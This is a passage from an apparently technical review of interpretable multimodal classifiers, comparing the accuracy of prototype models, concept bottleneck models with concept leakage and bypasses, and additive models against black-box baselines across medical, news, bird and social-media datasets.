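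One test comes close to isolating how deciding by vote affects accuracy. Replacing the vote with an ordinary neural layer gave an accuracy of 89.6%, against 89.8% for the vote, a difference of fewer than two of the 832 test patients. The vote may have been the less accurate of the two, because Lopez Pellicer and colleagues give the system's accuracy as 89.2% elsewhere in the same paper. Their results for the three diagnoses agree with the lower figure. The system correctly identified 95.0% of normal patients, 78.6% of those with osteopenia and 92.6% of those with osteoporosis, and weighting these by the number of patients in the dataset also gives 89.2%. If that figure is right, the vote is 0.4 points behind the neural layer, or about three patients.

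Two other baselines make the prototypes look better:

| Classifier for scans and records | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| ProtoMedX with the prototype vote | 89.8% |
| ProtoMedX with a neural layer in place of the vote | 89.6% |
| Ordinary neural network | 87.8% |
| ProtoMedX trained without prototypes | 85.5% |

Removing the prototypes altogether lowers performance by 4.3 points, but removing only their vote barely lowers it. This is probably because the prototypes help mainly during training, when they draw patients with the same diagnosis together in the embedding. After that, a vote and a neural layer reach nearly the same answers. Contrastive training for nearest-neighbour votes had a similar effect in meme classification, improving both the standard head and the vote.

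ProtoMedX loses its advantage over the ordinary network when both use only scans, scoring 87.5% against 87.8%. Both also learned to predict bone density, the measurement that defines the three diagnoses. Without this extra task, ProtoMedX lost 2.5 points. On the same scans, a ProtoPNet scored 64.1%, or 72.4% with the density task added, and xDNN scored 71.0% with ProtoMedX's image encoder. Prototype classifiers can thus differ by more than 23 points on the same data, compared with the 0.3-point gap between ProtoMedX and the ordinary network.

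### Prototypes as a training aid only

If prototypes help mainly during training, a black-box classifier might benefit from them too. *Team LEYA in 10th ABAW Competition* (Ryumina, Axyonov and colleagues, 2026) tests this in a contest to detect ambivalence or hesitation in videos of people answering questions about changing their behaviour. The classifier combines the scene, the face, the voice and a transcript. One version also has a prototype head, with 16 prototypes per class, that adds a term to the training objective. An ordinary linear classifier still produces the label, so neither version is interpretable by design.

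The team trained single models and ensembles, which average the probabilities of five models trained from different random initial weights. The scores are macro F1, and a negative gap means the version with prototypes scored higher.

| Model and test data | Without prototypes | With prototypes | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model, average of validation and public test | 82.7% | 83.3% | −0.6 points |
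| Ensemble, average of validation and public test | 81.3% | 81.9% | −0.6 points |
| Single model, final private test | 68.3% | 65.2% | 3.1 points |
| Ensemble, final private test | 70.2% | 71.4% | −1.3 points |

On the final test, the single model scored lower with prototypes and the ensemble scored higher. The ensemble comparison is more reliable because a single model's score depends partly on its random starting weights, and averaging five models reduces that effect. But sampling error could account for a 1.3-point difference on a small set of videos, and every system scored more than 10 points lower on data its developers couldn't see. The results are compatible with a small benefit from prototypes or none.

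### CAMP: sharing prototypes across modalities

CAMP, the multimodal prototype classifier whose score rose by 2.8 points with fine-tuned encoders, provides the broadest comparison. Lopez Pellicer and colleagues tested it on 16 public datasets with different combinations of images, text and tables, including memes, skin lesions, pet adoptions and rental listings. They designed it for modalities that complement each other, such as a scan and a patient's history, where neither describes the other.

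CAMP first converts each modality's embedding to a common length. A gate then gives each modality $m$ a weight that depends on its converted embedding $z_m$, and adds up the weighted embeddings:

$$z = \sum_m g_m z_m, \qquad g_m = \frac{e^{u_m}}{\sum_{m'} e^{u_{m'}}}, \qquad u_m = w_m^{\top} z_m$$

The weights $g_m$ always sum to 1. For one rental listing, the gate gave 61% of the weight to the table of facts about the property and 39% to the description.

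The prototype head compares the fused embedding with each class's prototypes and scores each class by averaging its few highest similarities. For example, if the head averages the top two similarities and they are 0.9 and 0.7, the class scores 0.8. The system assigned the rental listing to the class for prices between $100 and $120, and it can show the three nearest prototypes of that class as its reasons.

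CAMP has an unusual way of training the modalities to share these prototypes. It compares how each modality uses a class's prototypes across all the class's cases, rather than pulling together the embeddings of each case, as CLIP's training does. CLIP's approach suits a picture and a caption that show the same thing, but with a scan and a patient's history it could erase the information that only one of them contains. Suppose a disease has three prototypes, and scans of patients with the disease spread their similarity over them in shares of 50%, 30% and 20%, while the records spread theirs 10%, 10% and 80%. Matching the two patterns would mean moving 60% of the weight. Training reduces the optimal transport distance, which measures how much movement is needed, until the same prototypes define the disease in both scans and records, though any one patient's scan and record can still differ.

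With frozen encoders, the average scores were:

| Classifier | Average over 16 datasets |
|---|---|
| Plain prototype classifier | 0.745 |
| Neural head | 0.767 |
| ProtoMedX | 0.771 |
| AutoGluon | 0.808 |
| CAMP | 0.814 |

The neural head, CAMP's closest counterpart, uses the same frozen embeddings. Plain prototypes score about 2.2 points below the neural head, and CAMP scores 4.7 points above it. CAMP's average lead over AutoGluon, an automated system that trains and combines models, is smaller, at 0.6 points. CAMP matched or beat AutoGluon on 11 of the 16 datasets, with only about 660,000 trainable weights. The point differences are based on an average that mixes accuracy with AUC and a measure of agreement for ordered categories such as price bands.

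Lopez Pellicer and colleagues added the parts of the training objective to the plain version one group at a time:

| Added to the training objective | Average score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (plain prototypes) | 0.7445 | |
| Separate the classes and keep prototypes different from one another | 0.7538 | +0.0093 |
| Keep every prototype in use and specific to one class | 0.7658 | +0.0120 |
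| Anchor prototypes against drifting towards rare cases | 0.7852 | +0.0194 |
| Align the modalities' use of prototypes | 0.8139 | +0.0287 |

The prototype classifier matches the neural head only after the second addition, and the alignment step contributes most. As intended, the steps also reduced the share of prototypes not used for any case from 26.6% to 2.3%, and the measured disagreement between modalities from 0.40 to 0.12. The gains from the earlier steps may depend on the order in which they were added, but removing the alignment step from the complete system also lowered performance the most, by 0.029.

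The ablation shows that the loss from plain prototypes is not inevitable. It is weaker evidence that prototypes are better than a neural head, because the neural head received no comparable help. On the bone scans, training with prototypes helped a neural layer as much as it helped the vote. A neural head trained on CAMP's finished embeddings would show how much of the 4.7 points comes from the prototypes themselves, but the results Lopez Pellicer and colleagues presented at ICML 2026 don't include one. They don't include a neural head on fine-tuned encoders either, so the fine-tuned CAMP's first place on all 16 datasets doesn't show the accuracy gap between prototypes and a neural head.

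The gain also takes extra effort to achieve. *Deep Prototype Learning* (2026), a survey of prototype methods in medical imaging, notes that several of them match black boxes on their own benchmarks only through more complex architectures and training. CAMP's objective has five terms, which developers have to balance for each new dataset. Lopez Pellicer and colleagues ran 50 tuning trials per dataset.

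CAMP also has an advantage when a scan or test result is missing, as often happens in hospitals. The gate divides the weight among the modalities that are present. With one modality removed, the fine-tuned CAMP averaged 0.724, compared with 0.692 for AutoGluon. On the skin-lesion data without the photographs, the frozen version scored 0.894 and AutoGluon 0.493. This advantage probably comes more from the gate than from the prototypes, and a black box with the same gate might do just as well.

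## What does it cost to decide through named concepts?

A prototype classifier can show a doctor which earlier patients a new one resembles, but it doesn't name what they have in common. A concept bottleneck model does, because it computes the label only from its scores for named concepts. In published tests, this restriction has lowered accuracy by anywhere from 0 to 26 points. Where accuracy didn't fall, the concept scores sometimes carried information that the concepts' names don't describe.

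### One news item, from photo and abstract to label

Moreau and colleagues, whose concept bottleneck came within 0.4 points of a fine-tuned CLIP model, sort news items into sports, music, food and technology. Each item has a photo and an article abstract. For example, the photo might show a runner crossing a finish line, and the abstract might report that she has won a national title.

CLIP's encoders turn the photo and the abstract into two embeddings, and the model lays them end to end. The next layer, the bottleneck, turns this long list into one score for each of 195 concepts. In the simplest version, a linear head turns these scores into a label. With invented numbers and only three concepts, its sums look like this:

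| Concept | Score | Weight for sports | Contribution | Weight for food | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athletic performance | 0.9 | 3 | 2.7 | −1 | −0.9 |
| Championships | 0.8 | 2 | 1.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Recipes | 0.1 | −1 | −0.1 | 4 | 0.4 |
| Total | | | 4.2 | | −0.5 |

Sports has the highest total, and an editor can see that athletic performance contributed most to it. She can also change a score and recompute the label, which researchers call a concept intervention. If the article were not about a championship, setting the championship score to 0 would lower the total for sports to 2.6.

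Each training item needs a score for every concept, as well as a label. Moreau and colleagues asked a language model, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, to propose the concepts. A larger CLIP model then scored how well each photo matched each concept, and a text model did the same for the abstracts. The researchers treated the sum of these two model-generated scores as the item's "true" score for that concept.

### Three ways to train a bottleneck

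Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, compared three training methods. Joint training adjusts the whole model at once to reduce a combined error:

$$L = L_{\text{label}} + \lambda L_{\text{concepts}}$$

The number $\lambda$ sets how much the concept scores matter relative to the label. Sequential training first fits the concept scores, freezes that part of the model and then trains the head on the predicted scores. Independent training also fits the concept scores separately but trains the head on the true scores, so the head receives predicted scores only when the model is in use.

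Koh and colleagues tested all three on photographs of 200 bird species and on knee x-rays. The concepts were 112 attributes, such as wing colour, for the birds and ten findings, such as bone spurs, for the x-rays. The x-ray task is to grade arthritis from 0 to 3, so its score is the typical size of the error, and lower is better.

| Model | Birds, accuracy | Gap | Knees, error |
|---|---|---|---|
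| Standard network | 82.5% | | 0.441 |
| Joint bottleneck | 80.1% | 2.4 points | 0.418 |
| Independent bottleneck | 76.0% | 6.5 points | 0.435 |
| Sequential bottleneck | 75.7% | 6.8 points | 0.418 |
| Standard network, also trained to predict the concepts | 83.8% | −1.3 points | 0.425 |

The bottleneck does not reduce performance on the knee-grading task. Radiologists use these same findings to assign the grade, so the concepts leave out little that the grade depends on. The sequential model needed only about a quarter of the training data to match the standard network, as the restriction argument would predict for a small set of well-chosen inputs.

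Koh and colleagues also derive a limit on the benefit for a simple case, in which the concepts are noisy weighted sums of the inputs and the label is a noisy weighted sum of the concepts. With many training cases, the independent bottleneck's estimation error is at most this fraction of the standard model's:

$$\frac{k/d + r}{1 + r}$$

Here $k$ is the number of concepts, $d$ is the number of inputs, and $r$ is the ratio of noise in the concepts to noise in the label. With 10 concepts, 1,000 inputs and four times as much noise in the label as in the concepts, $r$ is 0.25 and the fraction is 0.26/1.25, or about 21%. The formula assumes that the concepts contain everything the label depends on, which is roughly true of the knee grades but much less certain for most other tasks.

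Every bottleneck loses accuracy on the bird images. The loss looks larger against the network in the table's last row, which learned to predict the attributes as a side task but didn't have to use them to choose the label. That network beat the joint bottleneck by 3.7 points. Training on concept labels helped, much as prototypes did for the bone scans, but making the network decide through those concepts lowered accuracy.

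The ranking changed when Koh and colleagues pasted each species onto one kind of background for training and another for testing. The standard network's accuracy fell to 37.3% and the joint bottleneck's to 51.8%. The concept scores depended less on the background because many species share an attribute such as black wings, so the training photos showed it against many backgrounds.

Joint training loses the least accuracy on ordinary bird photos because it can adjust the concept scores to reduce errors in the predicted label. However, the adjusted scores may no longer measure the concepts they are named after.

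### When a score reveals more than its concept

Researchers call this problem leakage. Moreau and colleagues measure how much more a concept's predicted score reveals about the label than its true score does. They call this concept-task leakage:

$$\text{leakage} = \frac{I_{\text{predicted}} - I_{\text{true}}}{H}$$

$H$ is the uncertainty about the label before anyone sees a score. The mutual information, $I$, is how much seeing the predicted or the true score reduces that uncertainty. A negative result counts as 0. Both $H$ and $I$ are in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

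Suppose the four news categories are equally common, so $H$ is 2 bits. In this invented case, the true score for "athletic performance" is 1 for every sports item and 0 for everything else. It separates sports from the rest but doesn't distinguish food from music, and it carries 0.81 bits about the label. Now suppose that joint training produces these scores instead:

| Category | True score | Predicted score |
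|---|---|---|
| Sports | 1 | 0.90 |
| Food | 0 | 0.12 |
| Music | 0 | 0.08 |
| Technology | 0 | 0.04 |

Each category has its own predicted score, so the score identifies the label and carries all 2 bits, even though an editor would read the last three scores as "no athletic performance". The leakage is (2 − 0.81)/2, or 0.59. A sufficiently flexible head could classify every item from this one score, and the explanation would still refer only to athletics. Moreau and colleagues saw a milder form of this early in training, when their model's scores for athletic performance differed between food, music and technology articles for no good reason.

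Rounding every score to yes or no would erase the differences between 0.12, 0.08 and 0.04. In *Caption Bottleneck Models*, Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026) note that combining such rounded scores with independent training greatly reduces leakage but also significantly lowers accuracy. Their own approach states the concepts in generated text instead of scores.

A bottleneck can also match a black box without using the meaning of its concepts at all. Suppose an embedding has two numbers, $a$ and $b$, and the best linear head computes $3a + b$. A bottleneck turns them into two concept scores, $c_1 = a + b$ and $c_2 = a - b$. A linear head on the scores can then compute

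$$2c_1 + c_2 = 2(a+b) + (a-b) = 3a + b$$

which is exactly the black box's answer, whatever names $c_1$ and $c_2$ have. The same can happen with hundreds of concepts if both the bottleneck and the head are linear.

Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, demonstrated this on photographs from 100 classes. They replaced sensible concepts with random strings of letters and, in another test, with terms from an article on Roman law. The linear bottleneck still scored over 85%. Adding a non-linear step before the concept scores made the choice of concepts matter. Accuracy with meaningless concepts fell by roughly 25 points but stayed far above the 1% expected from guessing, so the extra step only reduces the problem.

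With sensible concepts and the non-linear step, the bottleneck scored 82.3%, compared with 91.3% for a linear head on the same embeddings. Training the bottleneck to imitate the linear head's outputs raised its score to 85.5%. With a stronger image encoder and a different model for scoring the concepts, the gap shrank to 0.4 points (96.1% against 96.6%). Tapli and colleagues warn that imitation may bring leakage back, so it's unclear how much of this improvement comes from better concept scores.

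A simple check for leakage is to shuffle the concept labels among the training images and retrain. The labels then no longer describe the images, so a model that depends on the concepts' meaning should do no better than chance. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) applies this test to its own design and reports no sign of leakage.

### f-CBM: less leakage on news and birds

Moreau and colleagues' main system, f-CBM (the f stands for faithful), changes an ordinary joint bottleneck in two ways to reduce leakage while keeping the accuracy of joint training.

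The first is a leakage loss, an extra term in the training objective. It squares the difference in the leakage formula, so it penalises concept scores that contain either more or less information about the label than the true scores do. Training requires calculating how a tiny change in a score would affect the loss, which is impossible if the formula sorts scores into bins. So Moreau and colleagues place a small bell curve around each score and add up the curves to estimate how common each value is, overall and within each category. They phase the loss in gradually so that the model can learn the concepts first.

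The second change is a more flexible output layer, a Kolmogorov–Arnold network. Each concept's contribution to a category follows a learned curve instead of a straight line, and the contributions are still added together, as in a generalised additive model. For sports, the contribution of "championships" can rise with its concept score and then level off. A linear output layer can't do this, so joint training might distort the concept scores to compensate.

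On the news items, the flexible layer halved the error in the concept scores, from 0.220 to 0.107, and reduced leakage from 0.208 to 0.145. The leakage loss reduced leakage more, from 0.279 to 0.075, while accuracy fell only from 98.2% to 98.0%.

The full comparison covers two datasets with images and text, two with text alone, and two sizes of CLIP. Every model, including the black box, is fine-tuned.

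| Data | CLIP size | Black box | f-CBM | Gap | Independent training | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News with photos | Base | 98.5% | 97.7% | 0.8 points | 97.3% | 1.2 points |
| News with photos | Large | 98.5% | 98.2% | 0.3 points | 97.9% | 0.6 points |
| Birds | Base | 91.3% | 79.3% | 12.0 points | 66.2% | 25.1 points |
| Birds | Large | 95.8% | 85.3% | 10.5 points | 72.3% | 23.5 points |
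| AG News (text) | Base | 90.6% | 90.6% | 0 points | 86.6% | 4.0 points |
| AG News (text) | Large | 91.5% | 90.7% | 0.8 points | 86.2% | 5.3 points |
| DBpedia (text) | Base | 100.0% | 99.2% | 0.8 points | 97.3% | 2.7 points |
| DBpedia (text) | Large | 99.3% | 98.9% | 0.4 points | 98.1% | 1.2 points |

With CLIP-base, the independent model has identical accuracy, concept error and leakage on DBpedia and on the news items, so one of the two sets of results may be a copying error.

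For news, deciding through concepts lowers the score by less than a point. Two rival bottlenecks scored slightly higher than f-CBM with CLIP-base, at 98.1% and 98.3%, but their leakage was 0.388 and 0.377, compared with 0.005 for f-CBM. Removing nearly all the measured leakage therefore lowered the score by about half a point. However, the task is easy because Moreau and colleagues used only 4 of the dataset's 24 categories, and those four (sports, music, food and technology) share little vocabulary. Telling apart closely related categories would be a harder test of the same concepts.

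The bird task also uses only 15 of the 200 species. The bird collection has no text descriptions to serve as a second modality, so Moreau and colleagues generated them from each bird's annotated attributes, which also serve as the concepts. Every model therefore receives a paraphrase of the concepts as input. This should help a concept bottleneck most, yet f-CBM still trails the black box by 12 points.

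The attributes themselves probably didn't cause the drop in accuracy. Koh and colleagues' joint bottleneck lost only 2.4 points on all 200 species, using the same number of attributes and no text, although nobody measured its leakage in that comparison. Moreau and colleagues replaced the yes-or-no attributes with scores from a CLIP model, which may be less reliable. They also had far less training data, since their 15 species account for only about 900 of the collection's photographs. Leakage prevention can't fully explain the drop, because the two rival models trained without a leakage loss were even less accurate, at 69.8% and 70.2%.

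f-CBM's 13-point lead over independent training on the birds needs some caution too. Its concept scores were further from the true ones, with an error of 0.200 against 0.121. With CLIP-large, it also leaked more than the independent model, 0.045 against 0.025, although Moreau and colleagues write that f-CBM leaks far less than every competitor on all datasets. Some of the lead may come from information that the concept names don't cover.

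The leakage formula could also miss some of this information because it scores one concept at a time, and a low score for each concept doesn't guarantee a low total. If the bird figure of 0.026 with CLIP-base is an average per concept, 112 concepts that each leaked different information about the label could in principle reveal all of it. In practice the leaked information overlaps, so the total is probably much smaller.

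### Correcting the concepts by hand

Interventions, which replace wrong concept scores with true ones, are a more practical test. If a head uses the concepts as named, these corrections should improve its predictions. If the scores also carry hidden information, the corrections erase it. In the invented news example, a food item has a score of 0.12 for athletic performance. Correcting it to the true value of 0 makes the concept score more accurate but removes the only sign that the item is about food.

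Moreau and colleagues ran this test on the news items, correcting more and more concepts. f-CBM was the only model that kept improving. The independent model improved at first, then levelled off and declined slightly. Corrections barely affected one of the leaky alternatives and made the other less accurate.

Koh and colleagues had found the same pattern on the knee x-rays. Correcting just two of the ten findings reduced the typical grading error from over 0.4 to about 0.3, which would make the model useful to a radiologist who can spot a bone spur. But when they trained a joint model with a very low $\lambda$, which gives the concepts much less weight than the label, correcting all ten findings slightly increased its error.

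The test shows little if the true values reveal the answer. For the birds, Koh and colleagues gave every member of a species the same attributes, chosen by majority vote. If most crows in the data have black wings, every crow is labeled as having black wings. Correcting enough attributes therefore nearly identifies the species, and they acknowledge that this makes their bird results optimistic.

### Eye tumours in three kinds of scan

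Medical concepts can come from the reports that doctors already write. *A Concept-based Interpretable Model for the Diagnosis of Choroid Neoplasias* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents MMCBM, a system that distinguishes three tumours at the back of the eye: melanoma, haemangioma (a benign growth of blood vessels) and cancer that has spread from elsewhere. The system uses ultrasound and two kinds of images made with fluorescent dyes.

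GPT-4 extracted findings from the reports of 97 patients, and two senior eye doctors checked and amended them to produce a final list of 103 concepts. For each concept, Wu and colleagues trained a simple classifier to separate the embeddings of images with that finding from those without it. The direction that best separates the two groups represents the concept, and a new image scores highly on it if its embedding points in that direction. A linear head turns the scores into a diagnosis.

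With all three kinds of scan, MMCBM had an F1 of 91.0% (95% confidence interval 88.2 to 93.4), compared with 89.2% (87.9 to 90.6) for a black-box model. The intervals overlap, and the test set had about 57 patients (20% of the 285 who had all three scans), so a single patient could account for the 1.8-point difference. The result is consistent with a small loss of accuracy, a small gain, or no change.

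It also doesn't show that the model's performance depends on what the concepts mean. Scoring an embedding by its direction is close to taking a weighted sum, and MMCBM has 103 such scores for only three diagnoses. This resembles the linear design that performed well with random strings. Wu and colleagues did compare the ten highest-scoring concepts for each patient with those that eye doctors had marked, and 54% matched. The doctors also marked about ten concepts per patient, so roughly half of the top ten shown to a reader are concepts a specialist would have chosen.

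Seeing the model's concepts still seems to have helped junior doctors. Six of them diagnosed 51.9% of cases correctly on their own and 65.5% when they could see and adjust the concepts. Two senior doctors scored 91.4% both ways. Even with the concepts, the juniors did much worse than the model alone, and the study doesn't show whether the concepts helped more than any other hint from an accurate classifier would have.

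### Concepts shared by pictures and class names

*Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives CLIP two bottlenecks, one for images and one for text. The resulting system, MM-CBM, is multimodal in a different sense, because in the paper's classification tests it classifies only images. The only text is the names of the possible classes, so these results don't show what happens when a picture and its caption must be judged together.

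Both bottlenecks score the same concepts. The system multiplies the image's score for each concept by the class name's score for it, then adds the five largest products. If an image scores 0.8 for "whiskers" and 0.6 for "striped fur", and the word "cat" scores 0.7 and 0.3, those two concepts contribute 0.56 and 0.18 before rescaling. Because a new class needs only a name, the system can also classify images into categories it never trained on (zero-shot transfer). For these categories, it uses a general list of 15,000 concepts and adds all the products instead of the top five.

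Shi and colleagues compared MM-CBM with CLIP on the same frozen encoders. In the adapted setting, they trained MM-CBM's bottlenecks and a linear head for CLIP on each dataset.

| Images | CLIP, adapted | MM-CBM, adapted | Gap | CLIP, zero-shot | MM-CBM, zero-shot | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 98.0% | 97.5% | 0.5 | 96.2% | 95.3% | 0.9 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 87.5% | 84.1% | 3.4 | 77.9% | 75.7% | 2.2 |
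| Birds | 84.5% | 75.0% | 9.5 | 62.3% | 36.3% | 26.0 |
| Food | 95.2% | 93.4% | 1.8 | 92.9% | 84.3% | 8.6 |
| Pets | 95.1% | 91.2% | 3.9 | 93.5% | 76.6% | 16.9 |
| Textures | 82.1% | 75.6% | 6.5 | 55.3% | 50.2% | 5.1 |
| ImageNet | 83.9% | 81.9% | 2.0 | 75.3% | 66.1% | 9.2 |
| Average | | | 3.94 | | | 9.84 |

The accuracy loss is smallest when there are a few broad classes and largest for birds, where the classes differ in fine details. In zero-shot transfer, Shi and colleagues suspect that their general list lacks the attributes that distinguish bird species. Leaving out the birds lowers the average zero-shot gap to 7.2 points. Both systems start from identical embeddings, so these comparisons are clean, and they suggest that the loss depends heavily on whether someone has named the right details.

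Shi and colleagues also raised the scores of concepts labelled as present in each test image, which increased accuracy from 81.7% to 87.1% on ImageNet and from 76.5% to 83.2% on the birds. When they shuffled which labels belonged to which concepts, accuracy fell slightly on ImageNet and to 53.5% on the birds, so the names correspond to something in the model. But the concept labels for training came from an object detector that searched each image only for concepts associated with its correct class. If Shi and colleagues labelled the test images the same way, the corrections strongly hinted at the correct class, and the gains overstate what a person could achieve by looking at the picture.

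### Letting information bypass the concepts

When the named concepts leave out something important, a developer can let the missing information reach the label by another route. Ghosh, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Dividing and Conquering a BlackBox to a Mixture of Interpretable Models*, report results for such hybrids on the 200 bird species. All the models in this comparison use a network called ResNet-101:

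| Model | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Black box | 0.88 | |
| Post-hoc concept bottleneck | 0.76 | 12 points |
| The same bottleneck with a bypass | 0.85 | 3 points |

"Post-hoc" here means that the developer adds the bottleneck to an already trained network. Without the bypass, the new model still computes its label from the concept scores alone, so it is interpretable by design from the bottleneck onwards. The bypass is a second classifier that works directly from the embedding and learns to correct the first classifier's mistakes. The model adds the two outputs.

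The bypass recovers 9 of the 12 lost points, but the concepts no longer determine the label on their own. Suppose the concepts give "sparrow" 2.0 and "gull" 1.5, and the bypass adds −0.3 and 0.9. The model predicts "gull" by 2.4 to 1.7, although the concepts shown to the user favour "sparrow". Even when the concepts and the bypass favour the same label, a user who sees only the concepts can't tell whether the model needed them. Koh and colleagues point out a related problem with interventions: if someone corrects the wing colour, the bypass may still contain the old, incorrect information about it.

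Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, propose penalising a model during training for relying on the bypass. A developer could then choose in advance how much accuracy to give up for a fuller explanation.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that the field should stop trying to eliminate information beyond the named concepts. Real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete, so a model that uses only those concepts will often be too inaccurate for anyone to want to use. With only 22 bird attributes, an independently trained bottleneck scored 47.6%. A hybrid with 500 additional unnamed numbers scored 73.3%, and correcting its concepts still improved its predictions.

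This worked because training also penalised the hybrid for wrong labels when all 22 concepts were set to their true values, which trained the head to use them. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga then compared the five inputs with the largest weights in the hybrid and in the independent model. On average, the two models shared 4.3 of the five, almost as many as two independent models trained from different random starts (4.5). Without the extra penalty, the hybrid and the independent model shared only 2.0.

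These results refute the claim that leakage always makes interventions useless. They are weaker evidence that the explanation is intact, because 500 small weights can together outweigh five large ones, and the unnamed numbers raised accuracy by almost 26 points. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a bottleneck without leakage can't fully explain its predictions either if its concepts are incomplete. That seems wrong for the step from concepts to label, because the label follows entirely from the concept scores the model shows, even if the model is inaccurate. A user who wants to correct the model may prefer the hybrid, but one who has to justify a decision by the stated concepts would need the pure bottleneck.

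Ghosh and colleagues try to keep these two kinds of prediction apart. Their system sends each photo either to one of several small models that apply logical rules to the concepts or, if none of them suits it, to an unexplained network. A user can then tell which predictions rest on the rules. On the bird photos, the rule-based models handled 90% of the images with an accuracy of 0.86, and the whole system scored 0.84, compared with 0.88 for the black box. The black box also did badly on the hardest photos, the ones left to the unexplained network, so its accuracy on the other 90% is probably above 0.88. The rules therefore probably lose more accuracy than the 2-point difference between 0.86 and 0.88.

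## Can additive models and decision trees match models that mix the modalities freely?

An additive model can only add up the separate contributions of each modality, so it can't capture interactions between them. In the most direct test, this limit barely reduced performance on six of seven collections of social media posts, but reduced it by 19 and 30 points on two sets of questions about pictures. Decision trees can capture these interactions, but the trees that perform nearly as well as a black box are hard to follow.

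### What an additive model gives up

A classifier of a text $t$ and a picture $v$ is additive if its score has the form

$$f(t,v) = f_T(t) + f_V(v)$$

Each part of an additive model can be anything from a weighted sum to a deep network. A linear head on two concatenated embeddings, one per modality, is additive because each weight applies to a number from only one modality. A neural head usually isn't additive, because its layers can mix the modalities.

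Additive models can handle some labels that depend on both modalities. Suppose a meme counts as hateful only if the caption contains an insult and the picture shows a person. The model can give one point for each and require two. But it can't let the picture reverse the effect of the caption. Take four invented memes, with 1 for hateful and 0 for harmless:

| | Skunk | Cactus |
|---|---|---|
| "Love the way you smell today" | 1 | 0 |
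| "I could hug you all day" | 0 | 1 |

Of the four memes, only the two whose caption and picture match are insults. In any additive model, the scores of these two memes have the same sum as the scores of the other two, because each pair contains every caption and every picture once. The additive model with the smallest squared error therefore gives all four memes a score of 0.5. Every additive model has an AUC of exactly 0.5, so none ranks the memes better than any other. An additive model with a well-placed threshold can classify three of the memes correctly, but never all four.

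In *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, Hessel and Lee (2020) counted how often additive models fail to fit a logical rule in an idealised setting. With one yes-or-no feature per modality, additive models fit all 16 possible rules except the one in the table and its opposite. With three features per modality, they perfectly fitted none of over five million randomly drawn rules. Real labels don't follow random rules, so the loss on real data has to be measured.

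### Making a trained model additive

Hessel and Lee's method, empirical multimodally-additive projection (EMAP), takes one trained model and removes only the interactions between modalities. If a researcher instead trained an additive model and a freer one and compared their scores, the two might also differ in their settings, their random starting weights or how well they process each modality.

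EMAP runs the model on every caption in the test set with every picture, including pairs that never occurred together. The outputs form a table with a row for each caption and a column for each picture. EMAP then replaces the output for each real pair with

$$\text{row mean} + \text{column mean} - \text{mean of the whole table}$$

Hessel and Lee prove that their method's additive scores are the closest possible to the model's outputs, measured by squared error across every pairing of text and image. The method runs the model on each pairing, so 1,000 memes require a million runs. For their largest dataset, they therefore used random samples of 500 posts.

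If a model has learned the four memes above perfectly, every row, every column and the whole table have a mean of 0.5. Each score becomes 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the scores no longer distinguish the memes. Suppose another model outputs 0.9 and 0.6 for the first caption and 0.5 and 0.2 for the second. Its top-left score stays at 0.75 + 0.70 − 0.55 = 0.9, and the other three don't change either. This is because swapping the skunk for the cactus lowers this model's score by 0.3 with either caption, so the effect of the image doesn't depend on the caption.

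### Where additivity was free and where it was expensive

Hessel and Lee applied EMAP to their most accurate freely mixing model for each task. For the two question-answering datasets, this was LXMERT, a network pretrained on pictures and text together.

| Data and measure | Original model | Made additive | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQA 2.0, questions about pictures, accuracy | 70.3% | 40.5% | 29.8 |
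| GQA, questions about pictures, accuracy | 60.3% | 41.0% | 19.3 |
| Twitter, how text and picture relate, weighted F1 | 53.4% | 51.0% | 2.4 |
| Instagram, the author's intent, AUC | 91.3 | 91.1 | 0.2 |
| Instagram, semiotic relation of picture and caption, AUC | 74.4 | 74.2 | 0.2 |
| Instagram, contextual relation of picture and caption, AUC | 81.5 | 81.3 | 0.2 |
| Twitter sentiment, 4,000 posts, accuracy | 80.9% | 80.7% | 0.2 |
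| Reddit, which post is more popular, accuracy | 64.2% | 64.1% | 0.1 |
| Twitter sentiment, 600 posts, AUC | 75.5 | 75.9 | −0.4 |

The designers of VQA 2.0 and GQA balanced them so that neither the question nor the picture alone would be enough to answer correctly. The seven collections of social media posts were not balanced this way. On six of them, the additive version made the same prediction as the original model in over 95% of cases, about as often as two training runs of the same model agree with each other.

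On the larger Twitter sentiment set, a linear additive model scored 76.1% and a freely mixing one 80.9%. The freely mixing model still scored 80.7% after EMAP removed its interactions between text and picture, so nearly all of its 4.8-point lead came from handling each modality better. Comparing two separate models can therefore overstate the benefit of combining text and picture. An additive model can do well on this task if its parts are flexible enough.

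How much accuracy an additive model loses therefore depends on how much the labels depend on combinations of the modalities, and on whether the black box has learned those combinations. Hessel and Lee stress that EMAP describes one model on one dataset. Six of their seven collections have 4,000 posts or fewer, and learning combinations may take far more data. A better black box might learn some that these models missed, and an additive model would then fall behind on the same posts. Hessel and Lee didn't test Hateful Memes, but its deliberately built variants make it resemble the balanced datasets, so an additive classifier would probably lose accuracy there.

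Separate contributions also explain little when a model relies on combinations. In *MULTIVIZ*, Liang, Lyu and colleagues (2022) asked people to predict LXMERT's answers on VQA 2.0 from explanations of the model. People who saw only the importance of each word and image region were right 55.0% of the time. Accuracy was 65.0% for those who also saw the links between words and image regions, and 81.7% for those who saw every kind of explanation in the system. Each group had only three people, so the exact figures are unreliable.

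### Newer models and another measure

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 measure combinations by dividing up the information that two modalities carry about a label. *Information-Theoretic Decomposition for Multimodal Interaction Learning* (2026) defines the parts:

$$I(X_1, X_2; Y) = R + U_1 + U_2 + S$$

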